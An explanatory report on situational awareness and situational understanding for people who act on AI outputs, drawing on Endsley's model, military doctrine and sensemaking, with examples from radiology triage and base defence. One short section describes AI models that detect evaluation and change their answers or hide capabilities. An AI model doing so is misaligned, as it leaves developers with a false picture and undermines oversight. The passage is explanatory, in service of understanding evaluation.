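# Situational awareness and situational understanding for people who use AI outputs

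## What the terms mean and where they came from

Situational awareness is a person's perception of the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension of their meaning and projection of what comes next. Situational understanding is the set of conclusions about causes, threats, opportunities and gaps that a person reaches by applying analysis and judgement to that awareness. Both ideas developed among people who read instruments, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators. Many people now read the output of an AI system instead (a flag on a medical scan, a threat label on a vehicle, a drafted report) and must decide what to do with it, often without seeing how the system produced it.

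A patient comes into an emergency department after a fall, and software checks a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head for bleeding inside the skull. The software flags the scan on the radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a narrow product class for such software. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes a device that notifies chosen clinicians of an urgent scan but does not mark or highlight any place in the image. The scan also keeps its place in the ordinary reading queue. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, the software passes on only the triage and the notification from its image analysis, so the radiologist learns only that she should look at the scan soon.

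She needs to know whether there is blood, where and how much, what the patient's symptoms and medicines suggest, and how fast the patient may get worse. She also needs to know who else is waiting, because a flag on one scan may delay the reading of another patient's scan, which the FDA counts among the risks of these devices.

She also needs to know what the AI looks for, what it confuses with blood, how often its flags are right in a hospital like hers, and whether it processed this scan at all. A missing flag may mean a clean scan or a failed device. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one commercial product on 2,153 emergency head scans at Geneva University Hospitals, with the results hidden from the doctors. About 73% of the scans that the software flagged showed a bleed.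 The 101 false alarms included 35 cases of thickening in the brain's outer lining, 10 calcium deposits and 10 ordinary blood vessels. The software missed 53 of 331 real bleeds, and 27 of the missed bleeds were subdural, meaning that the blood had collected beneath the outer lining. A radiologist who knows these figures will expect a flag to be right about three times in four, and will not be much reassured by the lack of one when she suspects a thin subdural bleed.

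The FDA requires the labelling of such devices to state the intended patient population, the situations in which the device may fail, the compatible scanners and the test results. This information describes the software in general, so she can't use it to find out why the software flagged this patient's scan.

Mica Endsley is the human factors researcher whose model of situational awareness most of the field uses. In *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019), she writes that the user of an AI system must understand what the system knows and does not know about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do in the near future, and where its limits lie, including whether the user needs to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds the interventions available to the overseer and their likely consequences. A radiologist can intervene easily because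 she can open the scan and look. An analyst who receives a threat label based on a distant sensor may have no other view of the vehicle. Someone reading an AI-drafted report can see all of its text but cannot tell which documents the system never opened.

### The terms

Endsley published her definition of situational awareness in 1988. Researchers call its three parts (perception, comprehension and projection) levels 1, 2 and 3, and mostly write "situation awareness" for the same concept. The definition is still in use. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of how people and AI systems might work together in military operations, opens its chapter on situational awareness with the definition, and *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) applies it to emergency medical services that are considering AI.

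"Situational understanding" is a military term. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) uses it for coalition forces that pool their sensors and AI, but it also fits the hospital reasonably well. When the radiologist sees a bright crescent on the scan, recognises fresh blood and expects the pressure on the brain to rise, she has situational awareness. She reaches situational understanding when she also concludes that a minor fall hardly accounts for so large a bleed, that a blood-thinning drug may be the cause, and that nobody has yet asked about the patient's medicines.

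A mental model is a person's lasting picture of how a system works, which she uses to interpret what it is doing and predict what it will do. The National Academies distinguish this fairly stable, general knowledge from awareness of the present situation, which needs constant updating. For example, to doubt the software's flag on a patient, a radiologist needs to know both that the software sometimes confuses calcium with blood, which is part of her mental model, and that this patient has heavily calcified arteries, which is part of her awareness of the present situation.

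An opaque output is an AI result whose user cannot see the inputs, reasons or limits behind it. Opacity in this sense depends on what reaches the user. If the screen showed only the flag, the radiologist would be no better off with a ten-line rule than with a more complex model. People often attribute opacity to the kind of model instead, and the National Academies describe the "black-box" techniques behind much recent progress, especially deep learning, as inherently hard for people to understand.

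Designers have three main ways of giving the user more:

- Display transparency is information, shown while the system works, about its state, plans, reasons and uncertainty.
- An explanation is an account of why the system produced a given output, and it usually comes after the output exists.
- Drill-down is an interface feature that lets the user open successive layers of detail, from an output to its reasons and then to the underlying data.

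The Geneva software illustrates the last of these. It coloured the areas it had classed as blood on a heatmap, which the researchers kept in a separate archive. On one scan that Pedrini and colleagues reproduce, the coloured patch lies over a calcified stretch of the carotid artery. A radiologist who could open the heatmap from the flag would have a fair chance of catching the error. Preece and Cerutti recommend a similar approach, "layered explanations", for military intelligence.

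Authors use these terms differently, especially "transparency". *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses it to mean how much a system reveals about its internal workings and training data, which is different from a live status display. The paper also usefully distinguishes an explanation, which is information a system provides, from an interpretation, which is the understanding someone gains from it. A system can therefore provide a lot of explanation from which its user gains very little understanding.

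### From cockpits to AI

By most accounts, the phrase "situational awareness" began with military aircrew. American fighter pilots back from Korea and Vietnam used it for the quality that decided air combat, the ability to read an opponent's current move and anticipate the next one a fraction of a second before it came. By the early 1980s, engineers who designed displays for commercial aircraft had adopted it. They were replacing rows of separate instruments with integrated pictures of the aircraft's situation, and they wanted a name for what the pilot was supposed to get from them.

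By February 1993, when researchers met in Orlando for a conference on situational awareness, the idea had spread beyond the cockpit. The proceedings, *Situational Awareness for Complex System Operations*, edited by Gilson and two colleagues, have sections on flight decks, air traffic control, weather services, aerospace operations and emergency management. The editors' foreword attributes three well-known disasters to lost situational awareness: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the shooting down of an airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes, and the descent of Eastern Airlines flight 401 into the Florida Everglades. The settings were very different, but in each one people had to work out from displays what was going on, and they got it wrong.

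The editors admitted that the term seemed to mean something different to almost everyone. One contributor, Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, collected definitions that ranged from a pilot's knowledge of his surroundings in light of his mission to a trainable skill and a "sixth sense". He also argued that people in trouble seldom lack any picture of the world around them, and far more often have a faulty one. A radiologist who accepts an incorrect flag from an AI tool is likewise working from a faulty picture.

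Researchers later took the concept into anaesthesia, nursing and driving. With AI, people also have to be aware of the system itself. The National Academies include in this the system's status, its current and projected performance and the information it holds, and they call awareness of these critical to effective oversight. Operators of older automation needed this awareness too, but they could learn a fixed set of rules in training. Endsley points out that a learning system has no such rules and that its maker may update it every month, week or even day, so training an operator once is not enough.

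### Who counts as a user

The term "user" is too loose for most real settings, where one person types the query, another acts on the answer and a third is affected by the result. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles around a machine learning system and apply them to scenarios that include web advertising, loans, bail, medical advice and a military strike.

| Role | Who holds it | Medical advice | Military strike |
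|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Those who build or own the system | Software company, collaborating doctors | Staff of the coalition's militaries and their contractors |
| Operators | Those who give the system inputs and receive its outputs directly | Medical professionals | Analysts |
| Executors | Those who make decisions informed by the system | Medical professionals, the patient | Mission commander |
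| Decision subjects | Those whom the decisions affect | The patient | The target, or whoever the system identifies as the target |
| Data subjects | Those whose personal data trained the system | Other patients, study participants | Other individuals of interest and their associates |
| Examiners | Those who audit or investigate the system | A professional regulator | Members of a later tribunal |

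One person can hold several roles at once. Somebody who follows a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision subject. The roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues report that they debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor of a treatment decision, and they list both. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) adds that a role is a poor guide to what its holder knows, since an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without knowing machine learning as well.

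The six groups have very different needs. Creators want to improve the system. Decision subjects may want to contest a result, and data subjects may want their records deleted. Examiners who audit or investigate a system work on past outputs, usually under little time pressure.

Operators and executors are the main concern here, because they have to act on an output while the situation is still changing, and an opaque output weakens their awareness before anyone else's. An operator has to judge whether she asked the system the right question or gave it the right data, and an executor has to judge whether the answer is good enough to act on.

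When different people hold these roles, the executor sees only what the operator passes on. The mission commander may get everything the analyst has or a one-line summary, and any question he asks goes back through the analyst to the system. If the analyst cannot see why the system labelled a vehicle a threat, the commander cannot find out either. Tomsett and colleagues expected in 2018 that machines would increasingly fill some of the roles. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, acts as the operator whenever it queries another model and reports back. The person who reads its report is then an executor with no human colleague to question.

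### A model's awareness of its own circumstances

AI researchers also use "situational awareness" to describe a property of the model itself. *Taken out of context* (2023), an early paper on measuring it, examines how a language model might come to know what it is and recognise the tests that people run on it. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, counts a model as situationally aware if it knows about itself, can make inferences about its situation and acts on that knowledge. Its example is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and changes its answers, perhaps hiding what it can do. None of this requires the model to have experiences. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats awareness as a measurable functional capacity and leaves consciousness aside.

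Researchers have begun to describe AI systems in terms first used for people. Li and colleagues define a model's situational awareness as accurately representing its environment and anticipating future states, which is close to Endsley's wording for pilots. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies perception, comprehension and projection to the AI teammate itself, covering which signals it detects, how it represents what its human partner wants, and how far ahead it looks. In a paper on AI, "situational awareness" may therefore mean the person's awareness or the system's, and readers have to check which.

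In this report, situational awareness always means the person's awareness, not the model's. The distinction matters because greater awareness in the model can reduce the person's. If a model detects a test and behaves better during it than in ordinary use, the developer who reads the results will understand the system less accurately than if the model had not detected the test.

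## How a person forms situational awareness

Endsley's three-level model explains how a person reaches perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels in her definition of situational awareness. She published the standard version in 1995, a year after setting out the theory in a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the Orlando conference volume edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. Her definition limits perception to a particular region and period, and projection to the near future. The relevant elements of a situation depend on the job. A fighter pilot needs to know the position and speed of other aircraft, while the operator of an automated factory needs to know the state of the machines and the backlog of parts.

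Suppose an analyst guards the approach to a military base at night. She has a radar screen and a distant camera, and an AI system labels the vehicles that come into range. A truck appears four kilometres out, and the system labels it a "threat".

At level 1 she perceives the truck, its position, its speed of 40 kilometres an hour and the label. At level 2 she combines these facts and relates them to her task, which is to protect the fuel store. The truck has left the main road for a track that leads only there, so the turn matters more than the speed. At level 3 she projects that the truck will reach the barrier in about six minutes. A patrol needs four minutes to get there, so she has two minutes to find out more. A new analyst could read every figure on the same screens and still miss the meaning of the turn. Endsley expects this of novices in general, who may match an expert at level 1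 but fall far short at level 2.

### How goals, attention and memory build the picture

The analyst's current goal determines which mental model she uses, and the mental model determines what she looks for. She watches the track while she is protecting the fuel store, but she would watch the main road if her job were to bring in a late convoy. An event on the screen can also make her change goals. Endsley's example is a fighter pilot who is lining up a missile shot, detects a new aircraft and switches to working out what it intends. People need both processes, because someone who looks only for what her current goal requires will miss the event that should change it.

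Attention limits what anyone can take in. Endsley cites a study by Martin Fracker in which pilots divided their limited attention among the things that contributed most to the task. She concludes that better awareness of some things can mean worse awareness of others. In busy settings people cope by sampling one source of information after another, but they misjudge how the sources behave, forget what they have already checked, and favour what they see over what they hear. Under stress they also narrow their attention to a few central things. In 1972 the whole crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 concentrated on a problem with the nose-gear indicator and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. Endsley points out that this narrowing is hard for people to correct themselves, because they are often sure they are attending to the most important thing and could find out otherwise only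 by checking what they are ignoring.

What the analyst perceives then enters working memory, where people can hold and combine a small amount of information. Projection takes up much of this capacity because she has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules for predicting one from the other, and the appropriate actions. A novice has to do all of this deliberately, but an expert can match what she sees to a pattern in long-term memory that supplies the meaning and the forecast almost at once.

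Endsley borrows a more exact description of mental models from John Holland and colleagues' 1986 work on learning. In their account, a mental model contains two functions. The first, P, sorts real things into categories, many to one, so that trucks of all shapes count as "supply truck". The second, T′, describes how the things in a category change over time. For example, supply trucks slow down before the barrier. If x₁ is the situation now, P(x₁) is the analyst's picture of it and T′(P(x₁)) is her forecast. When the situation has become x₂, she can compare the forecast with her new picture, P(x₂). A mismatch means she put the truck in the wrong category or was wrong about how such trucks behave. People refine both functions over many comparisons.

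The mental model also supplies default values where facts are missing, which saves effort but causes some errors. If every truck on that road at night has been harmless, the analyst may assume that this one is too. Choosing the wrong category is worse, because she will use it to interpret each new fact. Endsley calls this a representational error. If the truck slows down, an analyst who believes the threat label may think the driver is probing the fence, while one who doubts the label may think he is looking for his turning. An AI label can be especially influential because it gives the user a category before she has looked for herself.

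### Awareness, decision and performance

Endsley separates awareness from the decision that follows it, and both from performance. Her main example is the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner. Drawing on an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein, she argues that the crew's error was in taking the aircraft for hostile, not in their rule for hostile aircraft, which was to warn them off and fire if they ignored the warning. The crew made that judgment after confusion over identification signals and without correct information about the aircraft's changes in altitude.

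*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) notes that someone who understands a situation perfectly may still make a bad decision because her training was wrong. For example, the analyst might see that the driver is lost but misremember her orders and raise a full alarm. Endsley (1990) found that better awareness was associated with better performance only among people who had the technical and operational skill to use it. Poor awareness did not always lead to poor performance either, if people realised how little they knew and adjusted their behaviour. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also supports distinguishing awareness from choice and action.

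In practice, the boundary between understanding a situation and deciding what to do can be thin. Klein found that experienced fire commanders seldom weighed alternatives, because once they recognised the kind of fire they knew what to do. Kathleen Mosier and Thomas Chidester found that aircrews made quick judgements from a few critical facts and then did a good deal of checking. The best crews obtained a substantial part of their information after they had decided. This is a reason for people who use AI outputs to keep the evidence available after they accept an output as well as before.

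### Awareness of the AI system

An analyst watching a road through binoculars needs to know what is happening on the road. If she works with an AI system, she also needs to know about the system and how they are dividing the work. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) calls these three kinds of awareness taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness.

Taskwork awareness concerns the job, here the truck, the fuel store and the patrol. Agent awareness concerns the AI system's status, abilities and confidence. The analyst must know whether the radar feed is reaching the system, whether it can tell a fuel tanker from a water tanker in the dark, and how much confidence it assigns to this label. Teamwork awareness concerns who is doing what. She must know whether the system has called the patrol, if it has permission to, and whether it will keep tracking the truck if she turns to another screen.

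The National Academies point out that when tasks pass between a person and an AI system during the job, the person has to keep track of who is doing what, just as the analyst keeps track of the truck's position. They also want people to monitor themselves, since an analyst who knows she is tired can hand over some of her tasks.

Forming situational awareness takes attention, and Endsley's model implies that this leaves less attention for other tasks. The National Academies propose studying people's awareness of eight things about an AI system: its status, assignments, goals, task progress, data validity, confidence, ability to do the task and projected actions. An analyst who kept checking all eight would have little time left for the situation they were analyzing. A designer therefore has to choose which of them to show at a given moment, based on what the user is trying to do.

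Confidence is a good example of the difficulty, because uncertainty can enter at several points. In their handbook *Designing for Situation Awareness*, Endsley and Debra Jones separate uncertainty in the data, in comprehension, in projection and in the decision. For the analyst these come apart as follows:

- The data may be uncertain because the radar position is a minute old or the camera disagrees with it.
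- With perfect data, she may still not know whether the truck is hostile.
- If she knew that it was hostile, she might not know whether it would keep to the track or turn back.
- Even with a firm forecast, she may not know whether sending the patrol would stop the truck or leave the main gate exposed.

Endsley's earlier theory already allowed for the middle two, as doubt about P and doubt about T′. Suppose the screen shows "threat, 87%". The figure presumably expresses confidence in the category. It does not forecast the truck's route, and it may not account for the age of the radar data. The analyst could easily read it as the chance of an attack on the fuel store, which is a different quantity and might be much lower. The mistake matters because, as Endsley observes, people can make good decisions under a lot of uncertainty, but a small shift in its sources can completely change their conclusion.

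### Team awareness and shared awareness

The analyst works with a commander, a patrol and perhaps a second analyst. Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. If two people need a fact and only one has it, team awareness is incomplete, however well that person knows it. Shared awareness is narrower, covering only the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. The analyst and the patrol leader must agree on where the truck is, but the patrol leader does not need to know the radar settings.

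More sharing is therefore not always better. The National Academies recommend giving each role its own display to reduce overload, with filters that let one person look briefly at what matters to another. They list four things that help a team: a clear statement of what each member needs to know, devices such as shared screens, shared mental models, and team processes. An AI teammate makes agreement harder, because a person and an AI system take in information from different sources and probably interpret it differently.

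A team's performance may depend more on the order of its communication than on the amount. Clint Bowers, Curt Braun and Paul Kline studied ten two-person crews of instrument-rated pilots on a desktop flight simulator, and reported the results in the volume that Gilson and colleagues edited. The better and worse crews did not differ significantly in how often they made any type of statement. The researchers then compared the single best crew with the single worst. In both, an expression of uncertainty tended to bring a response, but the best crew tended to follow the response with a plan and then an instruction, whereas the worst crew tended to follow it with more statements of fact. Two crews are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible. An AI assistant that answers each question with more facts could similarly leave its user without a plan.

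### Rival accounts

Nadine Sarter and David Woods complained early on that people used the term "situation awareness" intuitively, without an agreed definition. Their paper *Situation awareness* (1991) emphasises time, and defines awareness as having access to a coherent picture of the situation and updating it through repeated assessments. A pilot can have this access without holding every fact in mind, if she can retrieve the right one quickly. The importance of a fact also changes with time, and a routine warning can become an emergency if nobody notices it for long enough.

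In the Orlando volume, Kip Smith and Peter Hancock define situational awareness as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness". They build on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which the environment informs a person's knowledge, that knowledge directs her actions, and those actions sample or alter the environment. Smith and Hancock think awareness generates and tests a person's picture of the situation. Their evidence is that air traffic controllers who "lose the picture" often realise it as it happens, which would be hard to explain if awareness were only the picture.

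They also insist on a "normative arbiter", a source outside the person that sets the task and the standard of performance. Without one, they argue, nobody could say whether awareness was good or bad, because whatever the person happened to notice would count as the goal. For air traffic control, they sketch a "risk space" whose axes include the distance between two aircraft and their relative velocity. Safety thresholds divide the space into regions, and each region requires one course of action. John Flach makes a similar argument in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015). He treats the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of situations and criticises accounts that concentrate on mental structures.

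Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues differ most from Endsley. In their theory of distributed situational awareness (2006), people and tools both hold awareness, and the system as a whole has a level of awareness that no single member needs to have. *Is Situation Awareness All in the Mind?* divides the views by discipline: psychologists locate awareness in people's minds, engineers in the objects people use, and systems ergonomists in the whole system. The theory draws heavily on Edwin Hutchins's 1995 work on cockpits. No pilot can remember and act on all the information about an aircraft, so instruments and procedures hold much of it. When landing, for example, a pilot can set the flaps correctly on a signal without knowing the calculation behind it.

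In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) prefer this approach for teams of people and AI systems. They say that teammates with different subtasks need compatible rather than identical awareness, so each has to pass on only what the next one can interpret. In their framework, the person and the AI system each have a perceptual cycle, and a team cycle joins the two.

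The accounts differ less than the debate over them suggests. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* criticises Endsley's model as a series of distinct, linear steps, but in her 1994 chapter goals already direct perception and events change goals. Gao and colleagues also read the model as non-linear, and they point to work by Jonas Lundberg, who redrew it as a loop that closely resembles the perceptual cycle. Critics have a better case that Endsley gives the environment too small a part, since in her best-known diagram it is little more than an arrow leading into awareness.

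A disagreement remains about what the individual has to understand. Endsley and Stanton would both find fault with a base where news of a late delivery never reached the analyst. But on the distributed view, the analyst may not need to interpret the radar herself, so long as the system interprets it and passes her the right signal. This works for the flaps because the calculation is reliable and well understood. It is much riskier when the signal comes from an AI system whose errors nobody else can catch.

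### The charge of circularity

Investigators often name lost awareness as the cause of an accident. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which lack of situational awareness was the leading causal factor. Flach explained the problem with such findings in 1995. Investigators infer from a pilot's error that he lost awareness, then say he made the error because he lost awareness. This reasoning is circular if the error is the only evidence of the loss. Charles Billings, a human factors specialist at NASA, had made a similar objection at the Orlando meeting, saying that situational awareness is a construct and that constructs cannot cause anything.

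Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism in 2004. They argued that human factors researchers rely on "folk models", everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example was complacency, but their criticism also covered situational awareness. They said that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that researchers can measure. They also said that folk models are hard to refute and that people apply them to cases they don't fit.

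In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that awareness is a person's continuing diagnosis of a changing world, which can be checked against the actual state of that world. For example, a researcher can pause a simulation, ask the pilot where the other aircraft are and compare the answer with their actual positions before the pilot makes any error. Parasuraman and his colleagues also distinguish awareness from attention, memory, workload and performance. Endsley's reply, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), attributes the criticisms of her model to misreadings of it.

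The reply that awareness can be measured independently of performance is strong. Endsley's 1990 study found people with poor awareness who performed acceptably, which could not happen if "poor awareness" were only another name for poor performance. The National Academies also cite a meta-analysis in which she found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. Because this is a count of favourable studies by the model's own author, it is weak evidence of how large or dependable the effect is, but it does show that researchers can measure awareness and performance separately.

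Some elements of a situation are easier to check against an objective truth than others. Even altitude needs a convention, as Lloyd Hitchcock noted at Orlando, because it can be measured from the ground or from sea level. A researcher can still establish where the truck was, but whether it was a "threat" depends on what the driver intended, and perhaps nobody at the base could have known that at the time. An investigator who later learns the driver's intention can too easily count the analyst's ignorance of it as a loss of awareness.

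The objection therefore applies to a common use of the concept, but not to the concept itself. "The crew lost situational awareness" adds nothing to an accident report if the crash is the only evidence for it. "The whole crew was attending to the nose-gear indicator, and nobody was watching the altitude" is an explanation, because it identifies what the crew missed and why, and cockpit recordings could prove it false. Investigators who stop at "lost situational awareness" also tend to leave the blame with the operator.

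### Where a designer should look

Suppose the truck was a late water delivery whose driver had missed a turn. The analyst accepted the threat label, and the patrol stopped the driver at gunpoint. A designer would look at different parts of the base depending on which of the four accounts they followed.

| Account | What to examine first | Questions about the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley | The level at which awareness failed, and why | Did the screen show the age of the radar data? Did the analyst know which vehicles the AI system confuses? Could she see when the truck would arrive? |
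| Sarter and Woods | Whether she could update her picture in time | If the system revised the label, would she have noticed? How long would it take her to find the earlier readings? |
| Smith and Hancock | The standard she worked to, and the actions she could take to test her picture | Did her orders favour fast alarms over correct ones? Could she turn the camera towards the truck? |
| Stanton and Salmon | The route of information between people and tools | Did the gate office have the delivery on its schedule, and why did neither she nor the AI system receive it? |

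Endsley's questions are the most practical place to start because their answers lead directly to changes on the screen. She wants displays to combine some information for the user, such as by showing "six minutes to the barrier" instead of a distance and a speed. But she warns that a display that shows only high-priority items may hide what the user needs when their goals change. If the screen had shown only threats, the analyst might never have seen the ordinary traffic that made a lost driver a reasonable guess.

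These questions help less when the analyst did everything her screen allowed. If the delivery was on the gate office's schedule, she would not have learned about it from more training or a clearer label, and the designer should connect the schedule to her display. If her commander punished missed threats but not false alarms, she may have doubted the label and called the patrol anyway. In that case her awareness was sound, and the orders need to change.

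## How situational understanding goes beyond awareness

The analyst can have all three levels of situational awareness of the truck and still lack the further conclusions that count as situational understanding. Armed forces' definitions of situational understanding vary, and some are so close to Endsley's levels 2 and 3 that the term can seem unnecessary.

### The military definitions

Preece and Cerutti take their US Army definition of situational understanding from B. C. Dostal's article on unmanned aircraft in an Army newsletter. Dostal defines it as the "product of applying analysis and judgment to the unit's situation awareness". The aim is to determine "the relationships of the factors present" and to form logical conclusions about threats to the force or its mission, opportunities to accomplish the mission, and "gaps in information".

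A later U.S. Army glossary uses the definition from ADP 6-0, the Army's doctrine on command. It defines situational understanding as the "product of applying analysis and judgment to relevant information" to determine "the relationship among ..." and so help with decisions. These variables are the Army's planning checklists, which cover matters such as politics, terrain, the enemy and the time available. The later definition no longer mentions threats, opportunities, gaps or awareness. For people who use AI, the omission of awareness is the bigger change. Dostal's definition requires someone to be aware of a situation before she can understand it, whereas the "relevant information" in the later one could be an AI summary of a place she has never observed.

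British doctrine reaches understanding in two steps. Preece and Cerutti quote them from the 2010 edition of Joint Doctrine Publication 04 (JDP 04):

- Comprehension (insight) = situational awareness and analysis
- Understanding (foresight) = comprehension and judgement

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Understanding and Decision-making* (second edition, 2016) describes a similar progression in prose. A commander with awareness knows what has happened and is happening, "but not necessarily why". The Ministry illustrates the difference with a runner called Jenny, who covers 100 metres in under six seconds. People who know only this may refuse to believe it, but it makes sense once they learn that Jenny is a cheetah. The Ministry's terms overlap, however, because it also defines situational awareness as "the understanding of the operational environment" in the context of a commander's mission.

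The Royal Australian Air Force defines situational understanding as the accurate interpretation of a situation and of what the people in it will probably do. Dostal and the Ministry do not require accuracy. The Ministry describes understanding as a matter of degree, made up of "fallible, in-process theories", so a commander can have some understanding and still be wrong.

### Is it only comprehension and projection?

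There is a good case that it is. Endsley's level 2 already covers what the facts mean for a person's goals, and level 3 covers what will happen next. The cheetah example is plain comprehension, since the listener only has to move Jenny from one category to another. On this reading, British doctrine uses "awareness" for little more than level 1 and gives the upper two levels new names. Preece and Cerutti add to the confusion in their own layered model of AI and sensors, where they equate "insight" with situational awareness. In JDP 04, insight comes one step after awareness. The terms line up roughly as follows:

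| Question | Endsley | JDP 04 (2010) | Preece and Cerutti's layered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is there? | Perception | Situational awareness | Insight (situational awareness) |
| What does it mean? | Comprehension | Comprehension (insight) | Insight (situational awareness) |
| What comes next? | Projection | Understanding (foresight) | Foresight (situational understanding) |

The opposing case is that understanding adds causes, known gaps and judgement to awareness, and causes are the clearest addition. The analyst can correctly forecast when the truck will reach the barrier without knowing why the driver left the main road. The forecast is the same for a lost driver and an attacker until she acts. If she switches on a floodlight and a sign, a lost driver will probably turn round and an attacker probably won't. People can often predict what will happen without knowing the cause, but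 they need to know it to choose an intervention.

Endsley's three levels also leave out gaps in information, because they describe what a person knows. Dostal treats knowing what is missing as a result in its own right. When the analyst realises that nobody has told her whether the gate expects a delivery, she knows whom to ring, even though she has learned nothing about the truck. The Ministry wants commanders to ask what they know, where the gaps may be and how to fill them. It also advises them to recognise that information that doesn't fit now may become significant later. Endsley does cover gaps elsewhere, in her work on uncertainty and in her finding that people who realise how little they know can adjust their behaviour, but she doesn't include them in her definition.

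Judgement is harder to identify. The Ministry lists five stages of analysis: collating information, evaluating how far to trust it and its source, integrating it, interpreting it, and continuously reviewing the result. It adds that analysis "in itself is not understanding", which also requires judgement about when to use what one knows and when not to. The analyst may know that nearly every truck on the main road is harmless, but she still has to judge whether that record is relevant to a truck on this track at night. However, Endsley's comprehension also involves deciding what is relevant, and the Ministry concedes that observers cannot see understanding directly and have to infer it from behaviour, such as how a person compares and contrasts.

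Doctrine also uses "understanding" for knowledge that takes years to build, whereas Endsley limits projection to the near future. The Ministry's main example is Northern Ireland, where in 1969 the British Army tried methods from its colonial campaigns and they failed. By the early 1980s soldiers and police had learned enough to anticipate how particular communities would react to events. Police officers, locally recruited soldiers and battalions on two-year postings provided continuity, and the Army had outgoing and incoming intelligence staff overlap when units stayed for only six months. Endsley would call most of this knowledge a mental model.

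Endsley's model can therefore cover nearly everything in the military definitions, and treating situational understanding as a fourth level would be a mistake. An expert with a good mental model often grasps the cause of a situation along with its meaning. The separate term is still useful for people who rely on AI, because a system can give its user a category and a forecast without a cause or a list of what it did not check. The user then has some information at each of Endsley's three levels but very little of the understanding Dostal describes.

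The Ministry warned in 2016 that automated analysis relying solely on logic lacks judgement, intuition and empathy. That describes rule-based software better than current language models, which can write a plausible assessment of a driver's intentions. But an analyst who reads even a good assessment has not yet judged the driver's intentions herself.

### Sensemaking

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, worked with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman on sensemaking, which they described in 2006 as "a motivated, continuous effort to understand connections" among people, places and events in order to anticipate what will happen and act effectively. They distinguish this process from "situation awareness", the state of knowledge that a person reaches through it.

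In the data-frame account, a frame is a structure, such as a story or a map, that connects the facts. A few facts suggest a frame, which then guides the person to further facts and shows her how they fit together, so each depends on the other. When a fact doesn't fit, she can explain it away and keep the frame, or she can question the frame and perhaps replace it. She may notice a misfit by comparing her forecast with the next picture of the situation, as in Endsley's model. But a bad frame, like a wrong category in that model, can distort the evidence against it or keep her from noticing that evidence.

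Expertise does not always protect people from this. In *The doctrine of understanding and the illusion of control* (Defence in Depth, 2015), Chris Tripodi discusses Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, who knew more about the Arab world than anyone else in his government. Tripodi argues that Eden's memory of fascism in the 1930s and his faith in his own grasp of Arab thinking distorted his view of the threat from Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and led him to overreact. In Klein's terms, Eden kept the wrong frame despite having plenty of data.

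Endsley replies that sensemaking is only a part of how people maintain awareness. She regards it as a slow, deliberate process used mostly to explain past events, whereas drivers and air traffic controllers usually recognise a situation at once and look ahead. Her view seems right for a cockpit, but it fits less well where an intelligence analyst has an hour to work through many conflicting reports and much of the job is to explain what has already happened. The analyst's conclusions are situational understanding, and sensemaking is the process of reaching them.

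### The dance in the marketplace

Preece and Cerutti apply these ideas to coalitions. They use "coalition situational understanding" to mean the insight and foresight that allied forces build together from sensors, AI systems and people belonging to different partners. Their example scenario is invented, so it illustrates the term but is not evidence that the approach works.

Coalition forces are watching a public marketplace through the city's security cameras, and AI software classifies the activity in the video. When the software detects "violent" movement, the system retrieves recent recordings from acoustic sensors in the marketplace and finds rhythmic chanting. It passes both findings to an experienced person with local knowledge, who recognises a harmless ritual dance specific to the region.

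She is at level 1 when she notices the movement and the chanting, at level 2 when she recognises the dance, and at level 3 when she expects the dancers to stop once the ritual ends. The word "violent" is the software's interpretation, though it looks like an observation. Someone who has read only the alert is aware of what the AI system reported, but not yet of what is happening in the marketplace.

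Preece and Cerutti say that situational understanding lies in the inference that the activity is not a threat, which they describe as insight with foresight. To meet Dostal's definition more fully, she would also conclude that the alarm went off because the dance steps look like fighting, and that sending a patrol to stop the supposed violence might provoke some. She would also recognize that she does not yet know whether the sound covers the same minutes as the video, since it came from recent recordings.

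The chanting alone is weak evidence of what the crowd is doing, because crowds also chant at riots. A newcomer whose frame is already "riot" would hear it as confirmation. The local expert has a different frame, in which this chant and these movements belong together. The extra sensor was useful because its data reached someone with that frame.

Another local who has watched the dance every year would recognise it at a glance, without analysis, while a foreign officer might reach the same conclusion after half an hour of phone calls. By the military definitions, only the officer applied analysis, yet nobody would say he understands the marketplace better. The line between awareness and understanding depends partly on the observer, which is another reason not to draw it too sharply.

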